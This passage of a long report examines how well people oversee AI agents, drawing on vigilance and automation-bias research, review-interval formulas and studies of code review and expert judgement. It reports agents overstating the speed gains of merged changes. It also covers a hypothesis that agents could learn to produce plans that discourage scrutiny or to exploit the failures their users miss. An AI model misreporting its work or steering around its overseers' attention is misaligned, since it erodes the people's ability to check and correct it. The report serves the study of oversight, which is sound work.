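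Reviewers do stop some faulty work. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 pull requests in which agents tried to fix something. Maintainers, the people who run a project, closed some of these without merging them. Of those, 18.1% had failed tests and 15.3% contained an incorrect or incomplete fix. A failed test is a visible signal, and participants in the programming experiment also responded to signals of that kind.

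Problems that the tests don't cover are more likely to get through. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) reran 30 merged changes that agents had presented as speed improvements. Eighteen delivered the improvement by the researchers' standard, three improved speed by less than the agent had claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the software behaved on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The researchers selected changes that also modified a test, so the shares could differ for other work.

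One speed improvement in their dataset shows how a reviewer can give useful feedback without checking the main claim. The agent Devin proposed a change to Cal.com, a scheduling tool, and reported that it cut a calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. Three minutes later, a maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the new speed test. Another maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after Devin submitted it. Nobody reported repeating the measurement, so the discussion contains no independent evidence for the claim, though it may well have been true.

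Across the larger set of 1,262 performance fixes, maintainers were no more likely to accept a fix when the agent had included tests. The acceptance rate rose with the agent's track record in the project, from about a third to 70%. A good record is a sensible reason to expect good work, but a maintainer who relies on it may still merge a change that makes the software slower.

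## Why do careful people miss errors that are in front of them?

Careful people miss visible errors either because they can't tell them from acceptable work or because they suspect a problem but want more evidence before they object. Rare errors, long stretches of monitoring, trust in a usually reliable system and lack of practice can each cause one or both. Psychologists documented these effects in radar operators, pilots and plant operators long before AI agents existed, and some apply better than others to people supervising agents.

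### Telling bad from good, and being ready to say no

Signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s for tasks such as reading radar screens, separates these two reasons. It assumes that each action looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Dangerous actions look more suspicious on average, but some look routine, and some safe ones look alarming.

Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is how well a reviewer can tell bad from good. It is the distance between the average impressions of the two groups, measured in standard deviations, a unit of spread. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer says no. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and the criterion lies k standard deviations above the average safe action, then:

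false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(k)

catch rate = 1 − Φ(k − d')

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. With d' = 2 and a criterion halfway between the two averages (k = 1), a reviewer rejects 16% of safe actions and catches 84% of dangerous ones. If the reviewer can tell the actions apart just as well but raises the criterion until they reject only 1% of safe actions (k = 2.33), they catch only about 37% of dangerous ones.

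These formulas can also show why one approval screen works better than another. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a short description refused 45.0% of unsafe requests and 8.3% of acceptable ones, a d' of about 1.3. With the best screen, the rates were 75.8% and 14.2%, a d' of about 1.8. With that higher d', people who still refused only 8.3% of acceptable requests would have refused about 65% of unsafe ones. So roughly two-thirds of the increase in unsafe requests refused came from telling the requests apart better, and the rest came from greater readiness to refuse. This is a rough calculation that treats all the volunteers as one reviewer.

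The catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers fell over a session. They may have become worse at telling errors from correct work, started to need more evidence before flagging an error, or both. Nobody can tell which without their false alarm rate, meaning how often they flagged correct work.

### Why a strict reviewer drifts towards yes

Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. The strict reviewer in the example stops about eight of them but also rejects about 160 safe requests, so roughly 19 of every 20 rejections are mistakes. The lenient reviewer stops about four dangerous requests and rejects only 10 safe ones. The strict reviewer therefore prevents four or five more dangerous actions but causes about 150 more needless interruptions.

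Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each kind of mistake costs. To keep the total cost as low as possible, a reviewer should reject an action when its likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. The likelihood ratio is how much more often dangerous actions than safe ones give that impression, and the threshold is:

(share of safe actions ÷ share of dangerous actions) × (cost of a wrong rejection ÷ cost of a missed danger)

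The first fraction grows as dangerous actions become rarer, so the reviewer needs stronger evidence to justify a rejection. The following figures assume that d' = 2 and that a missed danger costs ten times as much as a wrong rejection:

| Dangerous actions among all requests | Safe actions the best reviewer rejects | Dangerous actions the best reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 98% |
| 10% | 17% | 85% |
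| 1% | 1.6% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 10% |

This imaginary reviewer is never tired or lazy and is equally skilled in every row. The catch rate still falls from 98% to 10%, only because rejection is so rarely the right decision.

A lenient criterion can be sensible for routine file edits, but it becomes dangerous when the reviewer also applies it to a request to delete a customer database. If 1% of requests are dangerous, the strict reviewer's criterion minimizes total harm when a missed danger is about 99 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. That ratio is plausible for a lost database but not for a misplaced comma.

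Two features of ordinary work push the criterion further towards yes than these consequences justify. An interruption usually burdens the reviewer, while a missed error may harm someone else, such as a customer. Reviewers who wrongly block an action also find out within minutes, when the agent stalls or a colleague complains, but they may never hear about a silent defect that got through.

### Rare targets

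People's criteria do appear to shift this way. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, a simplified version of airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

In a larger set of experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues attributed the effect to a shift in criterion (how readily people report a target), not a loss of sensitivity (how well they can tell whether a target is there). As targets became rarer, people missed more of them but also raised fewer false alarms. Several attempts to improve people's criterion failed. A short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback did work, and people then kept a good criterion for a while even when targets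 were rare again.

Some of the misses may be mistakes in responding rather than in seeing. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people correct an answer they had just given, and the effect of rarity largely disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues found that a chance to correct answers helped much less with harder images. Both kinds of mistake are plausible with permission prompts. Someone who has pressed "approve" 40 times in a row may press it again before taking in the text. A few seconds to withdraw the approval would help with that kind of miss, but not when the reviewer reads the text and fails to notice the problem.

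The rare-target effect probably transfers well to reviewing agents, since most of their actions are harmless. The exact percentages don't transfer, because people can spot a hammer in a picture at a glance but need to know the task to recognise a wrong travel date or a mishandled refund. The effect also supports Hossain and colleagues' warning about rare violations.

### The decline of vigilance

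During the Second World War, British radar operators sometimes missed the faint signs of submarines after long periods on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth (1948) studied the problem in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one each second. Twelve times each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it took a double step, and the volunteer had to press a key.

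The volunteers missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour of the two-hour watch, so most of the decline came early. Mackworth found that people kept up their performance if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or if they learned after each signal whether they had caught it. A telephone call during the watch, asking for better performance, restored attention for a time.

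This resembles watching an agent's browser live for errors. The double step lasted only a moment, just as a wrong click may quickly scroll out of view. Reviewing finished work is different, because the error stays on the page and the reviewer can go back to it. Answering permission prompts is in between. Each prompt requires a response, so the person can't drift off, but the response can become automatic.

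### Trusting a system that is usually right

A person who relies on a machine can fail in two ways. In complacency, the person checks too little because the machine has worked well so far. In automation bias, the person accepts what the machine reports without looking for contrary evidence or giving it enough weight. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) reviewed research on both and argued that they come from how people divide their attention.

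In 1993, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published one of the main experiments behind that review. Volunteers in a flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while also monitoring an automated system that was meant to detect and correct engine faults but sometimes failed. They noticed only about a third of the failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability varied over time. Other volunteers, who only had to watch the engines, noticed nearly all of the failures even when the system's reliability was constant.

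Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) measured automation bias more directly in an experiment. Students flew simulated missions, some with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable showed the correct information.

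An agent's final report can cause both kinds of error. The reviewer may not look for a problem that the report omits, or may accept its statement that a booking succeeded without opening the airline's website. The finding about competing tasks is especially relevant because people delegate work to an agent so that they can do something else. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the problem affects experts as well as beginners, and that neither simple practice nor instructions to be careful solves it. Volunteers in the simulators could check a gauge in a second, but checking an agent's work can take longer than the agent took to do it, which makes skipping the check more tempting and sometimes more reasonable.

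### Losing track of the work and losing the skill to judge it

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied how automation affects situation awareness. Volunteers made navigation decisions with five levels of computer help: the computer gave no advice, recommended an option, acted with the volunteer's consent, acted unless the volunteer vetoed it, or decided everything alone. Then the computer adviser failed and the volunteers had to decide for themselves.

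After the automation failed, people who had worked under full automation took longer to decide and had lower situation awareness. They had seen much the same information as the others but understood less of what it meant. The loss was smaller under intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris think the main cause was the shift from actively working on a problem to passively receiving the answer.

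This implies that even a complete trace of an agent's work can't replace the understanding that comes from doing the work. Mitchell and colleagues make the same connection and describe developers as distant from the code they have to review. The developer who needed a long time to change a font size in code his agent had written was in a similar position. But the experiment covers a much simpler case. Its volunteers chose among a few routes and could see when their adviser stopped working, whereas a person gets no signal to take over when an agent introduces a defect without any visible failure.

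Lisanne Bainbridge's essay *Ironies of Automation* (1983) considers how automation affects the operators of industrial plants over years. It is based on argument rather than an experiment. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to handle the unusual and difficult cases that the designers couldn't automate. Handling these cases takes skill and a current sense of how the process is behaving. Operators acquire both by running the plant by hand, which they no longer do. Bainbridge also observed that the first operators of an automated plant may manage well because they learned on the manual one, while their successors never had that chance. The most reliable systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

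Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents today are like Bainbridge's first generation of operators, who learned the work before it was automated. A plausible test of her argument will come when people who learned to program with agents have to supervise them. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which AI users lost skills or thought less critically, and warn that beginners may never acquire the expertise to take over. But much of that research concerns people who used AI to write or answer questions. It shows how people can lose practice at a task, but it is weaker evidence about whether supervising an agent harms their ability to supervise.

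### When experts adopt an agent's preferences

Many decisions in expert work have no single correct answer, so a reviewer can't simply check for an error. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (27 October 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked on such decisions with Claude Code. The accompanying paper, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, describes the participants as practitioners of causal inference, which uses data to work out what causes what.

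The analysts had to estimate what an advisory programme had done for the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end the programme. They made four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the analyst's agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for its option, not to distort the data, and to change its position if the evidence clearly pointed the other way.

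On average, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without any influence, the expected figure was 50%, because the coin would have matched the analyst's own choice about half the time. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* (2026) gives the share for each decision:

| Decision | The two options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
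|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | By production, or equally | 90% |
| How to compare the farms | Adjust for differences in their levels, or compare changes over time | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | All members, or only those in the programme | 81% |

The agents also swayed analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued for its own. According to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, 60% of these analysts switched when the agent favoured the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

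The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of the analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending the programme. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* (2026) reports that this difference narrowly missed statistical significance in the main analysis (p = 0.069) but reached it in a simpler one (p = 0.037). By that stage the analysts had a numerical estimate and a target to compare it with, so preference had less influence. But the agents' preferences could already have shaped the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme from the assigned preferences alone, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer.

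The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, but their explanations rarely revealed where their reasons came from. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Of those who completed the final questionnaire, 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's, yet the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the others. An organisation that asks its reviewers whether they reached an independent judgement may therefore get a sincere but unreliable answer. Programmers' self-reports were similarly unreliable, as they were highly confident in code whose defects they had missed.

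### Did the analysts do anything wrong?

Both options in this trial were defensible, so choosing the agent's option wasn't an error. TecnoAndroid argues that someone who follows a convincing and sound argument hasn't necessarily given up their independence. A human colleague might have been just as persuasive, but the trial didn't test this because it only compared agents with opposite preferences. The 86% also doesn't measure how often analysts would accept a false claim, because the agents had to be honest and drop any position that the data contradicted.

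The study has other limits. Mediafax notes that the researchers studied one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8, and strengthened the agents' preferences so that they could measure the effect. Agents in ordinary use may push their preferences less. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. A plan registered late protects less against choosing an analysis to fit the data, although a gap as large as 86% against 50% is unlikely to depend on such choices. Anthropic also makes the agent in the study, but the finding does not make its product look good.

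Working with an agent may also have improved the analyses. Eleven other analysts chose to work without one, and six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used an agent. The 11 also took longer, a median of 90 minutes compared with 65. But they selected themselves and had less experience on average, so the differences may be due to the analysts rather than the agent.

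If some of that benefit is real, telling experts to ignore the agent would be a poor remedy. The agent could help them make fewer mistakes on questions that have a right answer while also determining their answers to questions that don't. The second effect matters more when many people use the same model. Ten research teams that consult the same model may all lean the same way and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation, whereas if each team consulted a different colleague, the colleagues' preferences would partly cancel out.

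The researchers suggest remedies such as having the agent argue for both options and asking for the expert's view before the agent gives its own. The second may not be enough, since most of the analysts in the trial who had stated a view still switched when the agent disagreed. Stating a view first would at least leave a record of the switch. Turner suggests instructing the agent to point out such choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently.

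### Are the obstacles structural?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell and colleagues argue that these failures follow from how companies build and use agents, not from careless individuals. They summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". They point to the user's double role, the volume of material to review, and a decline in people's ability to supervise over time. As agents improve, people intervene less, so they lose both their grasp of the current task and the skill to judge it. This leaves them least prepared for the rare, difficult cases that still need a person.

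The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate systems on users' reactions. If tired users approve plans because the plans are fluent and easy to skim, and developers count those approvals as success, training could favour plans that discourage scrutiny. An agent might also learn which failures its users tend to notice. This is a hypothesis, and the paper doesn't show that it has happened.

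The most direct reply is that these are design problems, which people can fix. Langer and colleagues say an overseer needs self-control and suitable intentions as well as information and power. Each of these depends partly on the task, the tools and the organisation. In the same seminar report, Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg argue that many supposedly new problems of AI oversight are old ones, with a large body of research to draw on.

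The older experiments give this reply considerable support, because people did better when researchers changed the task rather than anyone's character. Mackworth's volunteers stayed alert when they had rest or feedback, Wolfe's kept a better threshold for reporting a target after practice with frequent targets, and the people in the flight simulator noticed most failures once they had nothing else to do.

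The evidence for incentives is weaker. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. When they saw deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI, they admitted ignorance far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. This suggests that money alone won't make people doubt a plausible answer. The result may not apply to a reviewer who can open a file or a bank statement, because the people in these experiments had no better source to consult.

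Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the reply. They accept that better tools are necessary, but argue that readers still need the energy and knowledge to evaluate an explanation, and that explanations may create misplaced trust. Better displays also can't fix a shift that is too long or a manager who rewards only output. They therefore also propose breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and separating the person who reviews an agent's work from the person who benefits from its approval. By "structural", they mean that individual effort can't solve the problem, but they expect these measures to help.

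The main disagreement is about time, because most of the measures that restored attention in the experiments take reviewers away from other work. If reviewers rest for half of each hour, supervise one agent at a time and regularly do the task by hand, the agent saves much less labour than it seems to at first. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users prefer systems without the safeguards that reduce overreliance. An organisation can probably spare the time for these measures only for its most consequential actions. It may also recover lost attention more easily than lost skill, because a tired reviewer can rest overnight, but someone who has never done the work can't learn to judge it during a break.

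## How often should someone look?

How often a person should look at an agent's work depends on how often faults arise, how fast they do damage, how much a review costs and how likely the reviewer is to notice a fault. A short calculation using estimates of these four things gives a sensible interval between reviews. The calculation works only for damage that builds up over time, because most scheduled reviews would come too late to stop a deletion that takes a minute. Many organisations also don't have enough reviewer time to check as often as the calculation would recommend.

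### Four ways to schedule a review

Suppose the agent that booked the Lisbon trip now arranges travel for a whole company, all day. Its supervisor could review the work on a schedule, such as at nine every morning. They could also review it when certain events occur, such as when the agent is about to pay for a non-refundable ticket, when it reaches a spending limit or when failed bookings set off an alarm. Other options are to review it at milestones, such as a finished itinerary for a group of 30, or to read a random sample of sessions.

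| Schedule | Main strength | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| By the clock | Someone looks even if nothing seems wrong | Damage that starts and finishes between two reviews |
| By event | Can stop an action before it happens | Problems that set off no event |
| By milestone | The reviewer sees a complete piece of work | An agent that never reaches the milestone |
| By random sample | Shows how common faults are in all the work | Most faults that occur only once |

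Event-based review works only if someone anticipated the problem. When the shop agent Luna forgot its own attendance rules, no payment failed and no limit was reached. Most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied raised no flag, so a person who waited for one would never have looked at them.

Checking only at milestones fails in a different way, when an agent gets stuck before reaching one. The agent that kept waiting for a reply from the wrong colleague would never have reached "code copied", so a supervisor waiting for that milestone would not have checked on it. Adding a deadline solves this, because the supervisor looks when the agent reaches the milestone or after an hour, whichever comes first.

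Hours can also be a poor measure of how much an agent has done. An agent that books travel may be idle all morning and then make 200 bookings in ten minutes after a conference announces its dates. In that case it makes more sense to review after every 50 bookings than after every four hours.

### A simple rule for the interval

The following rule is an illustration with invented numbers, and no one has tested it on agents. Suppose one review costs r dollars, faults arise at a rate of L per hour, and each fault costs c dollars per hour until someone finds it. The supervisor reviews every T hours and, for now, notices every fault.

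Reviewing costs r/T per hour. A fault can arise at any moment between two reviews, so on average it lasts for half the interval, T/2, and costs cT/2. With L faults per hour, the total is:

hourly cost = r/T + LcT/2

A longer interval makes the first part smaller and the second part larger. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives:

best T = √(2r/(Lc))

Suppose a review of the travel agent costs $50. The agent develops a fault, such as reading European dates in American order, once every 100 hours on average, so L = 0.01. It then keeps booking wrong dates, which costs $200 an hour in change fees. The best interval is √(100/2), or about 7.1 hours, roughly once per working day. At that interval, reviews and undetected faults each cost about $7 an hour.

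Computer scientists use almost the same formula to decide how often a long computation should save its progress. John Young derived it in 1974. His version uses the time needed to save instead of the review cost, and lost work instead of damage.

Nobody knows L and c exactly, but the rule takes a square root, which reduces the effect of errors in estimating them. If faults are four times as frequent as the supervisor thinks, the best interval is half as long, and keeping the old one raises the total cost by only 25%. A rough estimate is therefore good enough to choose between hourly, daily and weekly review, and the difference between seven and eight hours is too small to matter.

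The rate of faults also probably rises when the company switches to a new model, rewrites the agent's instructions or gives it a new kind of task. If faults were nine times as frequent in the first week after such a change, the best interval would fall to a third, about 2.4 hours. A supervisor could start there and lengthen the interval as reviews turn up fewer faults.

### When a review misses the fault

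People who reviewed agents' finished work in experiments often caught half of the errors or fewer, so the assumption that the supervisor notices everything is much too kind. Suppose each review catches an existing fault with probability q, independently of earlier reviews. On average the fault then survives 1/q − 1 reviews before one succeeds. Each failed review adds a whole interval to the half interval before the first, so T/2 in the formula becomes:

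average time until someone finds the fault = T(1/q − 1/2)

At q = 0.4 this is 2T, four times as long as before. The best interval drops to about 3.5 hours, and the total cost doubles from about $14 to $28 an hour.

| Review interval | Hourly cost if the reviewer catches every fault | Hourly cost if each review catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $51 | $54 |
| 3.5 hours | $18 | $28 |
| 7.1 hours | $14 | $35 |
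| 24 hours | $26 | $98 |

The company could also pay for a better review. If a review cost $100 and caught 80% of faults, the best interval between reviews would be about 8.2 hours and the total cost would be about $24 an hour, compared with $28 an hour for cheap reviews every 3.5 hours. With these numbers, it is worth paying up to about $133 per review to double the catch rate. So a supervisor who skims twice a day may do better to read carefully once a day.

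Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that missing a fault once doesn't make the reviewer more likely to miss it again. A reviewer who overlooked a fault on Monday may overlook it on Tuesday for the same reason, perhaps because they don't know the rule that the agent broke or because the trace doesn't show the date. At the extreme, the reviewer always notices 40% of the kinds of fault that occur and never notices the other 60%. More frequent reviews then shorten only the faults that the reviewer can recognise, so the best interval lengthens to about 11 hours. The remaining faults continue until something else reveals them, such as a traveller arriving at the wrong airport. To catch those, it helps to add a different check, such as comparing bookings with the original requests, or a reviewer with different knowledge.

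The rule also ignores fatigue. Suppose the supervisor goes from one review every 7.1 hours to one every 3.5, gets tired and catches 20% of faults per review instead of 40%. The average fault would then last about 16 hours, up from 14, despite twice as many reviews. These figures are invented too, but Anthropic's paid testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands after many prompts, so reviewing more often may not help.

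### Damage that is complete before the next review

Some faults don't wait. If the damage is complete within d hours and d is shorter than the interval, a review falls inside that window with probability d/T. The chance of catching the fault in time is therefore at most:

qd/T

"At most" is important because the reviewer also needs time to read, decide and undo.

Suppose the agent takes one minute to delete the company's travel records. Even a reviewer who notices everything and looks every 7.1 hours has about a one in 400 chance of looking during that minute. To have an even chance, the reviewer would have to look every two minutes. For actions like this, someone has to limit what the agent can do or approve the action beforehand.

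The other option is to make the damage slower, since lengthening d once often takes less work than shortening T permanently. If the company keeps deleted records for 30 days, a weekly reviewer has at least four chances to notice that they are gone. At a 40% catch rate, and again assuming independent reviews, the chance of noticing in time is about 87% (1 − 0.6⁴). Holding outgoing emails for an hour before they leave the company works the same way.

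Many actions can be undone only for a limited time. Suppose an agent books the wrong ticket, the ticket can be cancelled free of charge for 24 hours, and a reviewer catches 40% of faults at each review. A daily reviewer looks once before the deadline, so has a 40% chance of catching the mistake in time. A weekly reviewer has at most a one in seven chance of looking before the deadline, so the chance of catching the mistake in time is at most about 6%.

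### What a random sample finds

The travel agent may have far more sessions than anyone can read. Suppose the supervisor reads each session with a probability of 5%, chosen at random. If a fault is present in n sessions, the chance of catching it at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.05q)ⁿ

| Sessions that contain the fault | Chance of catching it if the reviewer notices every fault they read | Chance if they notice 40% |
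|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 20 | 64% | 33% |
| 60 | 95% | 70% |

A supervisor who reads a small sample of sessions is likely to find a mistake that the agent keeps repeating, such as leaving hotel taxes out of every quotation, but is very unlikely to catch a single disastrous booking. By the time the supervisor finds the repeated mistake, it has usually affected many travellers, so the supervisor has to search the unread sessions for other cases.

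Random sampling shows how common faults are overall, which a supervisor can't learn by reading only the sessions picked out by alarms or hunches. But even after reading 100 random sessions without finding a fault, the supervisor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of sessions contain one. If they notice only 40% of faults, that limit rises to about 7%.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

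Researchers who study the control of several robots by one person have worked on this since the early 2000s. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, described how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. This is its neglect time. The interaction time is how long the person must then spend on the robot to restore its performance. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can handle:

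fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If an agent can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs ten minutes of attention, one person can handle four agents (30/10 + 1), because the first can work alone while they spend ten minutes on each of the other three. Crandall, Goodrich, Olsen and Nielsen (2005) used the same two quantities in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* to predict how well people would manage teams of robots.

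The result is an upper limit because it leaves no time for other work and assumes the robots need help one at a time. In practice, several may need help at once, and later researchers added the time robots spend waiting to the calculation. A person also has to remember what each agent was doing. If that adds five minutes to each interaction, the fan-out in the example falls from four to three.

The interval rule leads to a similar estimate. If the $50 review takes half an hour, a full-time supervisor can cover 14 travel agents at one review every 7.1 hours, but only seven at one every 3.5 hours. If a company gives this person 28 agents, reviews will have to be less frequent or shorter, even if nobody decided that they should be.

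Neglect time is harder to measure for a software agent than for a robot. A robot stuck in a corner has visibly stopped making progress, but an agent can go on producing plausible work long after a mistake. The length of an agent's runs cannot substitute for neglect time, because it shows how long people do leave the agent alone, which may be longer than they should. Claude Code's longest turns grew steadily, without jumping when new models came out, and Anthropic suggests that growing trust among heavy users was part of the reason.

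A capability score doesn't provide a neglect time either. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Newer models can do longer tasks, but they still fail half of their attempts at those longer tasks, and the estimate doesn't show how soon someone would have had to step in.

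### When the work grows faster than the reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied code review at one software company as agents increased the amount of code, following 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 developers were opening about twice as many pull requests as before, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as created by AI.

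The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
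| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of unreviewed pull requests grew more than these percentages suggest, because the total number also grew. Of every 100 pull requests in the early period, about 11 had no human review. At the later volume, there would be about 310 in the same time, and about 99 of them would have no human review. This rough calculation suggests a ninefold increase.

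The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review and handled the extra work by approving it without comment, though they may have read some of it carefully first.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-created change. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had added little, or the automated reviews replaced it well enough. But these measures miss unnoticed defects, and the company may have applied the AI label more often to safe changes. The trend in review also comes from observing one company over time, so it doesn't prove that the extra code caused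 the change.

Comparing individual pull requests gives the opposite result. After the company set its goal, AI-created changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. Reviewers had much more work to get through, but they weren't singling out AI-created changes for less scrutiny.

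Anthropic reports the same shortage of attention among its own staff. According to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked by August. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything those agents wrote.

The average conceals large differences between departments. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the report's estimates of how long one person would need to read a week of their agents' output:

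| Department | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has only 168 hours. The estimates assume three words for every four tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces, and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is normal for easy prose but probably too fast for checking code or a contract. But nobody needs to read everything, because much of the output is probably intermediate work that a later version replaces, and tests can check some of the rest.

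The engineering figure still rules out supervising by reading everything. An engineer reading four hours a week would cover about 1% of the output. If they chose whole sessions at random, they would have less than a one-in-five chance of seeing a fault present in 20 sessions, even if they noticed every fault they read.

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents wait for human input during about 80% of their session time. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the 80% as the share of session delays caused by waiting for people, which would be a weaker claim. On either reading, employees had opened more agents than they could attend to or were busy with other things. Neither figure separates time spent waiting for a considered decision from time spent waiting for someone to return.

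An agent that has stopped can't do any damage, so waiting isn't necessarily a problem for supervision. Hochstein points out that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The danger is that a manager who sees idle agents will shorten reviews to get them moving.

Agents also do a poor job of showing which requests are urgent. One engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. This weakens review by event, because a person who receives 30 requests that all seem equally urgent has to work out which one matters. Employees have responded by building tools to manage their agents, including an agent that sorts other agents' requests. According to Business Today, 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026 were spent setting up, directing and supervising AI systems, up from 10% the previous autumn.

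### What oversight costs

McKinsey, a consulting firm, estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running an agent on a customer-service task in a bank, compared with 20 to 25% for the model's tokens. The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* quotes these figures from McKinsey's report. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive of the database company MongoDB, notes that the proportions will differ for other kinds of work.

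If tokens become cheaper, the share spent on people rises even if nobody does more review, so a high share doesn't mean that the bank reviews too much. It reviews too much if the reviews cost more than the damage they prevent, and McKinsey's percentages don't include that damage.

Banks want to review less because of these running costs. McKinsey expects that banks could cut them by more than half with a set of measures that includes checking a sample of outputs instead of every one. If all of the oversight cost came from reading outputs, a bank that went from reading everything to reading 5% would save roughly two-thirds of its variable costs. It would also leave 95% of the answers unread, some of which might wrongly refuse a customer a refund. McKinsey warns that in regulated work, the decision to check only a sample is about compliance and risk as well as efficiency.

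Small samples call for caution, according to the same report. In published evaluations of such agents, the least consistent gave a different answer to the same input about one time in four. A reviewer who reads one good answer therefore can't assume that the next customer with the same question got the same answer.

### What organisations and official guidance prescribe

Published guidance covers which actions need a person in more detail than how often someone should look. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, recommends letting agents read data without approval, requiring one reviewer's approval for low-risk changes, and setting stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamping.

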